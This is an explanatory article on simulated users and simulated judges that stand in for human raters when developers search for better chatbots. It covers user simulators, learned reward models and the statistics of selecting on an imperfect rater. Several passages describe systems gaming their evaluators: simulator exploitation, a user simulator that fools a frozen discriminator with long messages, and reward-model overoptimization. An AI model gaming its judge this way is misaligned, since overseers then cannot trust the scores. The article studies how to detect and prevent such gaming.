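# Simulated human raters in the search for software that must talk with people

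## Why human raters slow down automated search

Simulated human raters are programs that take the place of people in the development of conversational software, such as customer-service chatbots or telephone booking systems. Some play the person talking to the software. Others read a conversation and score it, ideally as a person would have. Developers use them because automated methods of improving software need thousands of judgements, and people cannot judge conversations fast enough to provide them.

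Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning differ in their mathematics, but both propose a version of the software, evaluate it, and use the result to propose a better one. Here, *search* means either method, and a *candidate* is a version that a search proposes for evaluation.

### One loop in two forms

Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. Each generation has two steps. Variation produces new candidates by altering existing ones or combining parts of them, and selection then keeps the candidates with the best scores. A candidate's score is called its *fitness*.

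AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs by giving a large language model some of the better programs and having it write altered versions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. For each problem, the user supplies an evaluator, which is deterministic code that runs every candidate and returns a number. If the aim is a graph with many edges and no triangles, the code can count the edges and subtract a penalty for triangles.

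Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy, which is a rule that fixes what the software does in each situation. Fitness here goes by the name of reward. In a flight-booking system the situation, or state, might be that the caller has named a destination but no date, and the possible actions might include asking for the date or confirming the destination. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explain how a designer can attach a small negative reward to every action and a large positive one to a completed booking. The system then learns to finish the job quickly, although nobody has told it how. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

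R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The caller's answer determines the next state, so the learning cannot advance by a single step until somebody, or something, has answered.

Reinforcement learning gets more out of each conversation. As the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* points out, an evolutionary method runs a whole policy several times and then judges it as a whole, so that one bad move in one situation shows up only indirectly in the total. A method that learns after every action can trace the damage to the move. Both methods nevertheless go round the same loop:

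1. Propose: the search produces a candidate, or adjusts the current one. This step needs no person.
2. Converse: somebody talks with the candidate as a user would. **A person is needed.**
3. Score: somebody turns the conversation into a number, or says which of two conversations was better. **A person is needed.**
4. Improve: the search keeps or reinforces what scored well, and returns to step 1. This step needs no person.

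Much of the best-known recent work avoids the two marked steps by working on problems that software can score. *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch as systems that evolve programs against automatically computed objectives, and the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines as coding agents that modify themselves and are scored on coding benchmarks. A script can also check whether a chatbot issued a refund, but it is much harder to write one that detects whether the customer felt dismissed.

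### What the conversations cost

Suppose a search tests 100 candidates in each of 50 generations, and each candidate needs 20 conversations of 10 minutes each. The search then needs 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations, which take about 16,700 hours of human time. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than eight years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent filling in ratings. These figures are illustrative, and a real search may need far fewer or far more conversations, but a Cambridge study did run 100,000 simulated training dialogues in 2005.

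Holding fewer conversations per candidate would speed up the search, but even twenty can be too few to tell similar candidates apart. Suppose people rate conversations on a five-point scale, and ratings of the same candidate vary with a standard deviation of one point. The average of 20 ratings then has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.32. If one candidate is truly better by 0.2 points, the search will select the worse one roughly one time in four. Eighty conversations per candidate would reduce that to about one time in ten, but would require 400,000 conversations in all. A sensible designer would discard the obvious failures after three or four conversations and use the rest to compare the closely matched candidates, which would probably save many conversations. But candidates become harder to tell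 apart as a search succeeds, because the survivors are increasingly alike.

When the evaluator is code, paying for more processors speeds up the search. Georgiev and colleagues mention a budget of 100 seconds for running one candidate. At that rate, the 5,000 candidates in the example would take one processor about 139 hours and twenty processors about seven. Georgiev's team also ran one of their problems with 2 to 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published result much sooner, but used more calls to the language model.

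Faster computers barely speed up a search that relies on human raters, because they shorten only steps 1 and 4. If those steps took 100 hours of machine time on top of the 16,700 hours of conversation, an infinitely fast computer would save less than one per cent of the total. Even if the candidate replies instantly, the person must still read the reply, think and type.

Hiring more people shortens the search. In principle, all 2,000 conversations in a generation could take place at the same time, and fifty generations would then take little more than eight hours. But researchers would still have to pay for 16,700 hours of work and find 2,000 people who are free at the same time for each generation.

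Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Schatzmann and colleagues estimated that even trivial dialogue problems have more than 100,000 combinations of state and action, while annotated collections of real dialogues at the time typically held about 1,000 dialogues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that using human feedback directly as a reward is "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

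### The first field to meet the problem

Interactive evolutionary computation ran into these limits long before chatbots did. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers and defined the field as evolutionary computation in which a human user replaces the fitness function. For example, the program shows twenty pictures, the user picks the attractive ones, and the program breeds twenty more from them. Researchers used the method to create images and melodies, fit hearing aids, and blend coffee.

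Takagi found that users could usually manage at most 10 or 20 generations, and he named fatigue as the field's biggest remaining problem. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, still used the figure of 10 to 20 generations per session, and thought that the vast majority of significant discoveries lay beyond it. When Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, had 16 volunteers breed pictures of shoes and faces, they limited the population to 20 pictures to avoid overwhelming the volunteers.

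A person who rates twenty generations of twenty pictures has to judge 400 pictures, but can take in each one at a glance. Sounds and films are harder to rate, as Takagi observed, because the user must go through them one at a time and compare each with the memory of earlier ones. Conversations are harder still, because they last longer than most sound clips and the rater has to take part in them.

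People also rate inconsistently, even when they aren't tired. Nobody can reliably tell a picture worth 62 points out of 100 from one worth 63, and Takagi reports that a coarse scale of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. He also warns that users rate each picture relative to the others in its generation, so the same picture may get a different score later. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because human raters still make some errors even when one option is plainly better.

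Users also want different things. An open question such as "How can I help you?" lets an experienced caller give every detail of a journey in one sentence, but it can irritate a caller who expects one question at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues conclude that designers cannot easily predict which behaviour will suit a diverse population, and that tests usually need many subjects to reach statistical significance.

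Takagi was fairly unconcerned about these fluctuations in human ratings. Simulations that used measured fluctuations had shown little effect on evolutionary search, and a user who wants an attractive picture will accept any within a range of good ones, which the search may reach in a few generations. This reasoning is fair when the person choosing is also the person who has to be pleased. It applies less well to a chatbot that will serve thousands of strangers, because the search must then estimate what people in general would think from the few who were asked.

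Woolley and Stanley expect users' criteria to shift during a search and regard this as a strength. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where many users share the work of selection and build on one another's pictures. Users there evolved a recognisable skull in 74 generations without setting out to make one. When the researchers made that picture the explicit target of an automated search with the same algorithm, all 20 attempts failed to reproduce it, although each ran for 30,000 generations.

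*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding out which statement of their problem would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only as results came in. An automated substitute with fixed criteria would be cheaper and more consistent than these experts, but it would keep rewarding what they wanted at the start.

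Takagi wrote that the older practice was to model human judgement and build the model into the optimisation, but he doubted that anyone could model something like personal taste perfectly. For that reason, interactive evolution had a person judge the results directly. Yet researchers in his field were already training models to predict a user's ratings, to spare the user some of the work.

### Talking and scoring

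A person who breeds pictures only has to choose among them. With conversational software, people have two jobs, talking with the software and rating it, which are easy to confuse because the same person often does both.

An online shop might want a chatbot to handle complaints about damaged goods. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, replies curtly when the chatbot asks twice for the order number, and eventually accepts a voucher. This is talking, because her replies shape what the chatbot does next. Scoring happens afterwards, when she or a supervisor who reads the transcript gives the conversation three points out of five.

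The shop can have a program, called a *simulated user*, write the customer's side of the conversation from the facts about the kettle. A human supervisor still reads and marks each transcript. If marking takes two minutes, the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example now take about 3,300 hours of human time, compared with 16,700 hours for the talking alone when people did it.

The shop can also automate only the scoring. Real customers write to the chatbot, and a program called a *simulated judge* assigns the points. This relieves the supervisor, but the customers must still spend their 16,700 hours. The shop could avoid that by testing single replies. It would take opening messages from old complaints, let each candidate answer them, and have the judge score the answers. This requires no customers, but it also doesn't show what a customer would have said next. The old transcripts don't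 show this either, because the customer's second message was a response to a different chatbot. Schatzmann and colleagues raise the same objection to learning from any fixed collection of dialogues, because it contains only the moves that somebody tried when it was recorded.

With both programs in place, the loop no longer includes a person. *Simulated rater* means either program or both together.

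The simulated caller and the simulated judge have separate histories. In the flight-booking case, researchers simulated the caller but scored the software by a fixed rule that rewarded a completed booking. Christiano and colleagues simulated the judge instead. Their software played Atari games and moved simulated robots, so it had nobody to talk to, and people only compared pairs of video clips. The researchers used these choices to train a *learned judge*, a simulated judge fitted to human ratings or choices (usually called a reward model), which supplied the reward at every step. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. This greatly reduced the human work, but the clips lasted only one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Comparing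 two ten-minute complaints about a kettle would take much longer.

The two substitutes also fail in different ways, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. A poor simulated user may be endlessly patient and give its order number at the first request, so even accurate scores would describe conversations that no real customer would have. A poor simulated judge may award points in a real conversation for a long apology that the customer skipped.

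Now suppose that the shop runs its search on simulated raters, and the chatbot's average rises from 3.1 to 4.2 points, but real customers give the final version only 3.2. The difference between how a candidate scores with simulated raters and how it scores with people is the *sim-to-real gap*. The gap is harmless if the simulated raters are one point too generous to every candidate, because they still put the candidates in the right order, which is all that selection needs. It does harm when the search finds candidates that suit the peculiarities of the simulated raters, so that fitness rises but customers notice no improvement. Such gains are called *simulator exploitation*, and on the shop's chart they look the same as real improvements. The main question is therefore when a gain with simulated raters is also a gain with people.

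## How simulated users and simulated judges are built

The way designers build simulated raters affects whether software that does better with them also does better with people. Some designers write a simulated user entirely by hand. Others train one on hundreds of thousands of logged conversations, or repeatedly compare its messages with those of real people. Simulated judges range from a written list of criteria to a model fitted to human choices.

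### Simulated users before language models

Most early statistical simulated users exchanged *dialogue acts* with the system rather than sentences. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as "request destination" or "provide date". Using labels meant that designers didn't have to reproduce the variety of human wording.

The *bigram model*, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini introduced in 1997, chooses the user's act by looking only at the system's last act:

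P(user act | last system act)

Designers estimate these probabilities by counting. If the system asked for a destination 200 times in a set of recorded dialogues, and the caller named one 150 times, the simulated caller names a destination 75% of the time when asked. The model needs only recorded dialogues with labelled acts, and it works for any subject. But it ignores everything before the last act. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a simulated caller who says it is flying from New York, then names New York again when the system asks for its destination. Conversations with such a caller are often long because it keeps changing its goal or repeating itself.

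The *Levin model*, by the same group, gives replies that make no sense a probability of zero. When asked for the date, the simulated caller can only give it or volunteer something else, such as the destination. The probabilities of these two replies indirectly set how cooperative the caller is and how much initiative it takes. Designers have fewer probabilities to estimate from recordings, but the model only suits dialogues in which the system collects such items, and the caller still has no memory.

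The *Pietquin model* adds a goal and a memory:

P(provide date | request date, goal, memory)

The simulated caller's goal is a table of items and values, and its memory records how often it has mentioned each one. A caller who wants to reach Boston therefore keeps asking for Boston. Pietquin (2005), in *Réseau bayésien pour un modèle d’utilisateur et un module de compréhension*, based this goal-directed user on a Bayesian network, a map of which variables influence one another. He chose the probabilities by hand, so the model needs no recorded dialogues, but its callers behave as he expected callers to behave.

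Georgila, Henderson and Lemon instead tried to learn from recordings how a reply depends on the longer history of the dialogue. Their predictions were best when they used the last four states. However, their description of a dialogue allowed about 10⁸⁷ states, so the recordings must have lacked many of the possible sequences.

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user that pursues a goal consistently and is simple enough to set up by hand. The goal consists of constraints, such as a bar that is central and serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The *agenda* is a stack of the acts the user has yet to perform. At the start it holds a statement for each constraint and a question for each request, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn, the simulated user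 takes one or more acts from the top.

In one example, the simulated user asks for a bar serving beer, but the system mishears this as a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulated user adds two acts to its stack, "cheap" and, above it, the correction "no, beer". It makes the correction first and gives the price range a turn later, once the system has confirmed the beer. When the system names a bar and its street, the questions about name and address drop off the stack, leaving only the phone number question and the goodbye.

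The model needs few probabilities because each item in the system's utterance adds one act to the stack. A designer only has to decide how likely each reaction is to one kind of item, and how many acts the user tends to perform at once. Schatzmann and colleagues set these values by hand and trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated dialogues, awarding 20 points for a completed task and deducting one point per turn. The system's performance levelled off after about 25,000 dialogues. They needed no recorded dialogues, but a simulated user of this kind can only do what its designer has foreseen. It cannot ramble or misremember what it wanted unless someone writes a rule for that. The later paper *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* therefore treats training on real dialogues as an important next step.

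### Language models that play the user

In a *role-played simulator*, a large language model writes the user's messages in full, without special training. The designer prompts it with a goal the candidate cannot see, the facts the user knows, a persona, and a rule for when to stop. For the shop in the earlier example, the prompt might say that the kettle arrived cracked, the customer wants a refund but will accept a voucher, she has the order number, she is short of time, and she leaves once she has an acceptable offer.

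In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) wrote careful prompts of this kind, telling the models to spread information over several messages, avoid long-windedness, make an occasional typing error, and produce an end-of-conversation marker once the goal was met. The simulated users were still too polished. Developers train these models to be thorough and helpful assistants, and the habits persist when a prompt asks for an impatient customer. Naous and colleagues found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

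A role-played simulator is popular because it needs only a description of the task, not human conversations. It usually errs by being too easy to serve. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked at how quickly users explain what they want. Two role-played simulators gave 70 to 77% of the details in the first message, compared with 56% for real users. A candidate that is bad at asking follow-up questions would therefore look better with such a simulator than with real users.

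Naous and colleagues' own solution was a *fine-tuned simulator*, a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Ordinary chatbot training teaches a model to produce the assistant's next message, but they trained their model, UserLM, to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. A conversation with K turns gives K + 1 training examples, because the model must also learn to produce an end marker where the real user left.

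UserLM also needs a goal, because without one it can't be steered towards a particular task. The WildChat logs don't state what each user wanted, so the researchers had GPT-4o read every conversation and summarise it. UserLM repeated the text of the summary when it was complete, so they settled on a general statement of the user's aim and left the details and wording to UserLM.

To check the result, the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that people actually used:

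perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(word i | everything before it))

Strictly, N counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. On conversations from a separate collection, the larger UserLM reached 7.4, and the best of the other simulators tested reached 20.8. UserLM also did better when the researchers started from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant.

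Fine-tuning on this scale needs hundreds of thousands of logged conversations, preferably with the kind of user the candidate will talk with. A shop with a few hundred old complaints would not have enough data on its own. A simulator trained on real messages may also repeat private details from them.

Fine-tuned simulators tend to lose track of the task. They end the conversation before stating every requirement, repeat themselves, or slip into the assistant's role. In Gul and colleagues' tests, UserLM conveyed only 64% of a task's details on average. Such omissions can make a good candidate look bad, because no chatbot can satisfy a requirement it was never given.

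### Training against a detector

Fine-tuning trains a simulator to assign high probability to the message a user actually wrote, but the same person could have said many other things at that point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore aimed for a simulator that writes messages a judge cannot distinguish from the user's own.

Their judge is a large language model that receives instructions but no special training. It reads the user's earlier messages and then two replies to the same message, one by the user and one by the simulator, in random order. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). The reward is

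reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means that the judge cannot tell, and earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because a reply that seems far more human than a human's is more likely to exploit the judge than to be realistic, as they had seen in early runs. The simulator writes four replies to each message, and the training reinforces those that score above their average.

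The method needs several past conversations from each person, since the judge needs examples of how that person writes. For the chat experiments, the researchers used 1,288 people with at least six conversations each. They acknowledge that the judge is the method's weak point, because a simulator can learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to detect. In a test with human judges, people picked the simulated chat reply over the real one 57% of the time, which gives some reassurance. On Reddit discussions the figure was 50%, no better than a similarity-based reward had achieved.

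Gul and colleagues used a *discriminator*, a small classifier trained specifically to tell real users from simulated ones. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts out as a fine-tuned simulator and then goes through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise, so any of these faults cancels the whole reward. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. A language model measures it against the full list of details, but the simulator receives only a vaguer summary, so it cannot score well by reading out its instructions. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator classifies the user as probably real. Termination adds a small bonus for leaving when everything has been said and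 deducts the same amount for leaving early.

The discriminator also has to keep up with the simulator. Gul and colleagues retrained it after every 25 steps of reinforcement learning, using real conversations, fresh simulated ones and some from earlier in the run. They then tried the same procedure with a discriminator trained only once, at the beginning. Three other detectors assessed the results, and a conversation passed as natural if it fooled at least one of them:

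| Training | Conversations that passed as natural |
|---|---|
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% |

The discriminator trained once was worse than no naturalness reward because it had only learned to recognise the simulator as it was at the start. In early tests, the simulator earned nearly the full naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Its conversations settled into a narrow range of lengths that the frozen classifier reliably classified as human but that were odd by any other detector's standard. Training without a naturalness reward at least did not push the simulator in that direction. Retraining the discriminator on the long messages, labelled as simulated, stops them from earning the reward.

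UserLM-2.0 was still detectable after retraining. The strictest of the three detectors, which was trained separately on each simulator's output, gave it an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 25% for the fine-tuned simulator that UserLM-2.0 started from. Reinforcement learning mainly taught UserLM-2.0 to stay on task. The share of its conversations that met all the researchers' conditions, including coverage of at least 80%, rose from 28% to 46%.

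Gul and colleagues also tried language models as judges of naturalness, but using them also worked less well than using no naturalness reward. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Wang's team, who used such a judge throughout. Wang's judge assessed single replies instead of whole conversations, and the capped reward and a penalty for unusual lengths may have prevented obvious ways of gaming it. Neither team tested which of these differences matters.

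UserLM-2.0 was trained on 199,249 logged conversations, but it is cheap to run. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11, compared with $205.20 when GPT-5.6-Sol plays the user. At those prices, the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example would cost $110 with UserLM-2.0 and about $205,000 with GPT-5.6-Sol. But the share of usable conversations falls as tasks become more complicated, to 13% for tasks with seven separate details.

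### Evolving the instructions

New products rarely have logs on that scale. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that searches for better role-play instructions without changing the language model, and evaluates them against a few hundred human conversations.

The method evolves a Python program that writes personas. Given a task, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, the program produces up to ten sets of instructions that vary how the customer communicates but keep the goal and the facts the same. The first version of the program varied terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. In each round, a language model edits the program, and the new version's personas talk with a fixed customer-service agent. The software summarises each conversation by 19 features of the customer's behaviour, including words per message, how early the customer gives identifying details,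 and how often the customer objects.

The program's fitness combines two measures. *Human-likeness* is the average probability, according to a classifier trained on these features, that the simulated users are real. This measure alone would favour ten copies of the most convincing persona, so *coverage* measures how well the personas as a group match the spread of real users. It sums two average distances, one from each real user to the nearest persona and the other from each persona to the nearest real user.

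Suppose there were just one feature, words per message, and three real users averaged 5, 10 and 30 words while two personas averaged 9 and 11. The real users are 4, 1 and 19 words from the nearest persona, or 8 on average, and each persona is 1 word from the nearest real user. Adding the two averages gives 9. To get a score between 0 and 1, the method divides this sum by twice the average distance between real users and subtracts the result from 1. The real users are 16.7 words apart on average, so coverage is 0.73. If the second persona averaged 29 words, coverage would rise to 0.91, because that persona would be close to the user who averages 30.

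The program evolved from general traits towards concrete habits. Some of its personas leave the order number out of their first message or answer only one question at a time, and its characters include a distracted commuter and a forgetful elderly customer. Difficult customers also emerged when the search started from four agreeable traits (politeness, openness, trust and patience), so the difficulty did not come only from the researchers' choice of starting traits.

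The method used 495 human conversations for two kinds of customer service. It still needs conversations from the relevant field, and it can match people only on the features that are measured. The classifier is also trained only once, an approach that failed for Gul and colleagues. The coverage measure is meant to prevent this failure by penalising personas that are far from any real user, but it may not be enough. On WildChat tasks, the evolved personas scored about the same for human-likeness (0.990) as real users (0.989), but they handled clarification no more like real users than the unmodified simulator did.

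### Judges that follow written criteria

The simplest simulated judge is a formula. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, built simulated users from act-to-act probabilities, much like the bigram model, and predicted whether each conversation had succeeded:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

h = patience / length + tanh(inclination) × [user ended with feedback] + 0.5 × [system ended with an answer]

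Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. Patience and inclination (the user's general attitude) run from −1 to 1. Suppose a patient user (0.9) has a conversation of length 10 that meets both conditions. If her inclination is positive (0.9), h is 0.09 + 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.31, and the predicted chance of success is 79%. If it is negative (−0.9), the predicted chance is 47%.

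This judge needs no human ratings, but the researchers concede that its weights are somewhat arbitrary. They also used it to show that a simulated user can resemble people more closely and yet predict a system's success rate less well. In six of ten comparisons, measures of resemblance and of prediction ranked the simulators in opposite orders. The judge's formula also supplied the success labels for the reference users, so the result shows that the two aims can diverge, but not how often they do with real people.

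A formula cannot measure whether an apology was tactful, so many developers give a language model the transcript and a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a scale. A rubric for the shop might award one point each for identifying the problem, not asking twice for the same information, offering a remedy that the shop allows, acknowledging the inconvenience, and ending promptly. The judge then scores the conversation from 0 to 5, or picks which of two conversations better meets the criteria.

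The designer needs no human ratings to start, although some would be useful for checking the judge. Rubrics work best for things people can write down, such as whether the simulated customer mentioned all six details of a task, and less well for qualities people recognise but cannot list. Gul and colleagues blame this for the failure of their language-model judges, since naturalness includes wording, pace, how well one message follows another, and much else that instructions don't capture. The judge's answer can also depend on which of two replies comes first, so Wang's team randomised the order.

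### Judges that learn from choices

A learned judge doesn't need anybody to state the criteria, because it derives its scores from people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If reply A has score r_A and reply B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the judge gives a brief apology with a voucher a score of 2.5 and a long apology without one a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that people will choose the reply with the voucher 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. A score of 2.5 can therefore be used to compare a reply with others, but not to tell whether it is good.

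Training starts with a network that reads a reply and gives it a more or less arbitrary score. For each human comparison, the software calculates the probability that the network gave to the person's choice, then adjusts the network to raise it. The less probable the choice was, the larger the adjustment. If the voucher reply scores 1 point higher than the long apology, the network gives the voucher a probability of 0.73. The adjustment is then proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if the person picks the voucher, or to 0.73 in the other direction if the person picks the apology. After enough comparisons, the network can score replies that nobody has rated, as often as the search requires.

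Christiano and colleagues trained their judge of video clips in this way, but assumed that 10% of answers were random. The 73% in the example then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%, and the prediction can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores. Without this adjustment, a few mistaken clicks on obvious pairs would distort the scores, because the model would give each of those answers a very low probability.

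A learned judge needs human comparisons of replies similar to those it will later score. The comparisons show which reply people chose but not why, so the judge may learn the wrong reason. If people chose replies that offered vouchers, and those replies also happened to be shorter, the comparisons fit a preference for vouchers or for brevity equally well, and the judge may give a curt refusal a high score.

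The formula also gives each reply a single score, as if there were one typical customer. If half of the customers strongly prefer a brief answer and the other half a detailed one, the choices split evenly and the two answers get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

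## What happens when search selects on an imperfect rater

A simulated rater can misjudge many candidates and still help a search, as long as people tend to like the candidates it scores highly. A short calculation gives the size of the benefit for a single round of selection. The calculation becomes less reliable over many rounds because the search changes the kind of candidate the rater has to score.

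### The gain from one round

Suppose the online shop has 100 versions of its chatbot. Each has a *true rating*, the average rating customers would give it if a very large number of them tried it. The shop doesn't know the true ratings, so it uses simulated raters to score all 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

The simplest assumption is that simulated scores and true ratings are jointly normal. Both then follow bell curves, and the average true rating rises linearly with the simulated score. Let s be the standard deviation of the true ratings, and r their correlation with the simulated scores. A version whose simulated score is z standard deviations above average then has a true rating, on average, r × s × z points above average.

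The winner is the version with the largest z. If e(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, then

expected gain = r × s × e(N)

The value of e(N) is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 100 candidates, a correlation of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5 points in the true ratings, the shop gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 2.51, or about 0.75 points, over an average version. With a perfect rater, it would gain about 1.25 points.

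Breeders of plants and animals have long used an equivalent formula, the breeder's equation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best.

Because e(N) grows slowly, testing 1,000 versions instead of 100 would raise the shop's gain only from 0.75 to 0.97 points. Keeping the 100 versions and raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the gain slightly more, to 1.00 points.

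### How many people a simulated rater is worth

Human ratings are imperfect too. If customers' ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of t, the average of k ratings has an error of t/√k, and its correlation with the true rating is s/√(s² + t²/k). Setting this equal to r and solving for k gives the number of human ratings per candidate that are as informative as the simulated score:

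k = (t²/s²) × r²/(1 − r²)

With t = 1.5, s = 0.5 and r = 0.6, this is 9 × 0.5625, or about five. The simulated raters therefore choose as well as the shop would if it tested each version in five customer conversations, or 500 in all. They would match 16 conversations per version at a correlation of 0.8, and 38 at 0.9. If customers were more consistent, with the one-point spread of the earlier example, raters with a correlation of 0.6 would be equivalent to only about two conversations per version.

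The shop can't get past this limit by running more simulated conversations, because they average out only the random variation between conversations. They don't reduce bias, which is the same every time the raters score a given version. For example, a judge may add half a point whenever a version apologises at length. If the correlation of 0.6 is what remains after the random variation has averaged out, the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.67 points across versions.

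The next table shows the expected gain from picking the best of 100 versions, if chance has the same spread of 1.5 points in both kinds of rating:

| Conversations per version | Gain with human ratings | Gain with simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

For the human column, we assume that the customers who give ratings are a fair sample of those the chatbot will serve. If the shop asked only its own staff, the human ratings would also be biased.

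*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) similarly estimates how many human respondents a language model is equivalent to when it answers a survey. Its method chooses how many simulated answers to use so that confidence intervals about real people remain valid, and treats that number as the estimate.

Extra simulated answers can make up for a small bias when a study only needs to find which of two options people prefer. In an example from *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), 72% of people agree with one message and 78% with another, and a study needs 100 people per message to detect the difference. The model's answers are slightly more variable than people's and have a bias of 0.2 percentage points, so the study would need 123 simulated answers in place of 100 human ones. But if the bias cancelled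 the entire six-point difference, no number of simulated answers would reveal it.

### Why the correlation does not stay fixed

Developers can measure how well simulated ratings correlate with human ratings only on versions that people have rated, and most of those were made before the search began. The search then favours versions that the simulated raters happen to overrate, and eventually produces versions unlike any that people have seen.

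The winner tends to be overrated even if the raters are right on average. Suppose each simulated score is the true rating plus an independent error. In the shop's example, the winner's simulated score is about 2.1 points above average, but its true rating is only 0.75 points above. If the average version scores 2.5, the winner gets about 4.6 from the simulated raters and about 3.25 from customers. The errors average zero across all 100 versions, but the version with the top score probably has a large positive error.

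This is the *optimiser's curse*, a name that *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes to Smith and Winkler in 2006. Harrison and March had described the same effect in 1984 as post-decision surprise. It also makes later choices harder. Among the ten versions with the highest simulated scores, the correlation between those scores and true ratings is only about 0.3, although the raters haven't changed.

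A judge can also be wrong about candidates unlike those it was fitted to. Suppose customers' average rating for a version with L-word apologies is 3 + 0.02L − 0.0001L², which peaks at 4.0 for 100 words and then falls. If the shop's old versions all used between 20 and 80 words, a judge fitted to their ratings could reasonably learn that every extra word adds 0.01 points. It would then predict a rating of 4.96 for 180-word apologies, but customers would give them 3.36, the same as they gave the 20-word apologies.

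Testing the judge on more old versions would not reveal the fault. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, uses data from randomised treatments, and has separate data set aside for evaluation. The model still ranks a treatment that achieves nothing as the best, because that treatment lies where data are sparse and the model's estimate is wrong.

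*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic controller that maximised average speed and produced worse commutes than ordinary human driving. Speed had seemed a sensible target because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive as they ordinarily do, but that correlation didn't hold once the controller optimised for speed.

### Disappointing winners and real decline

A winner may still have been the right choice even if it is worse than it looked. The shop's winner had an estimated gain of 2.1 points and an actual gain of 0.75, but no other version had a higher expected rating. This kind of *shrinkage* harms the shop only if it believes the estimate and, for example, launches a chatbot that isn't ready. *Decline*, in which people like later candidates less than earlier ones, is worse because the shop would have done better to stop sooner.

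Goodhart's law is an adage that covers both: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under the assumptions behind the selection formula, it can produce only shrinkage. The expected human rating rises by the same amount for every step up in the simulated score, however high the score already is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for a score that equals true quality plus independent normal noise. The share of any rise in score that is real is then

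variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

In the shop's example this is 0.36, the square of the correlation. It is never negative, so normal noise alone cannot make the expected rating fall as the score rises.

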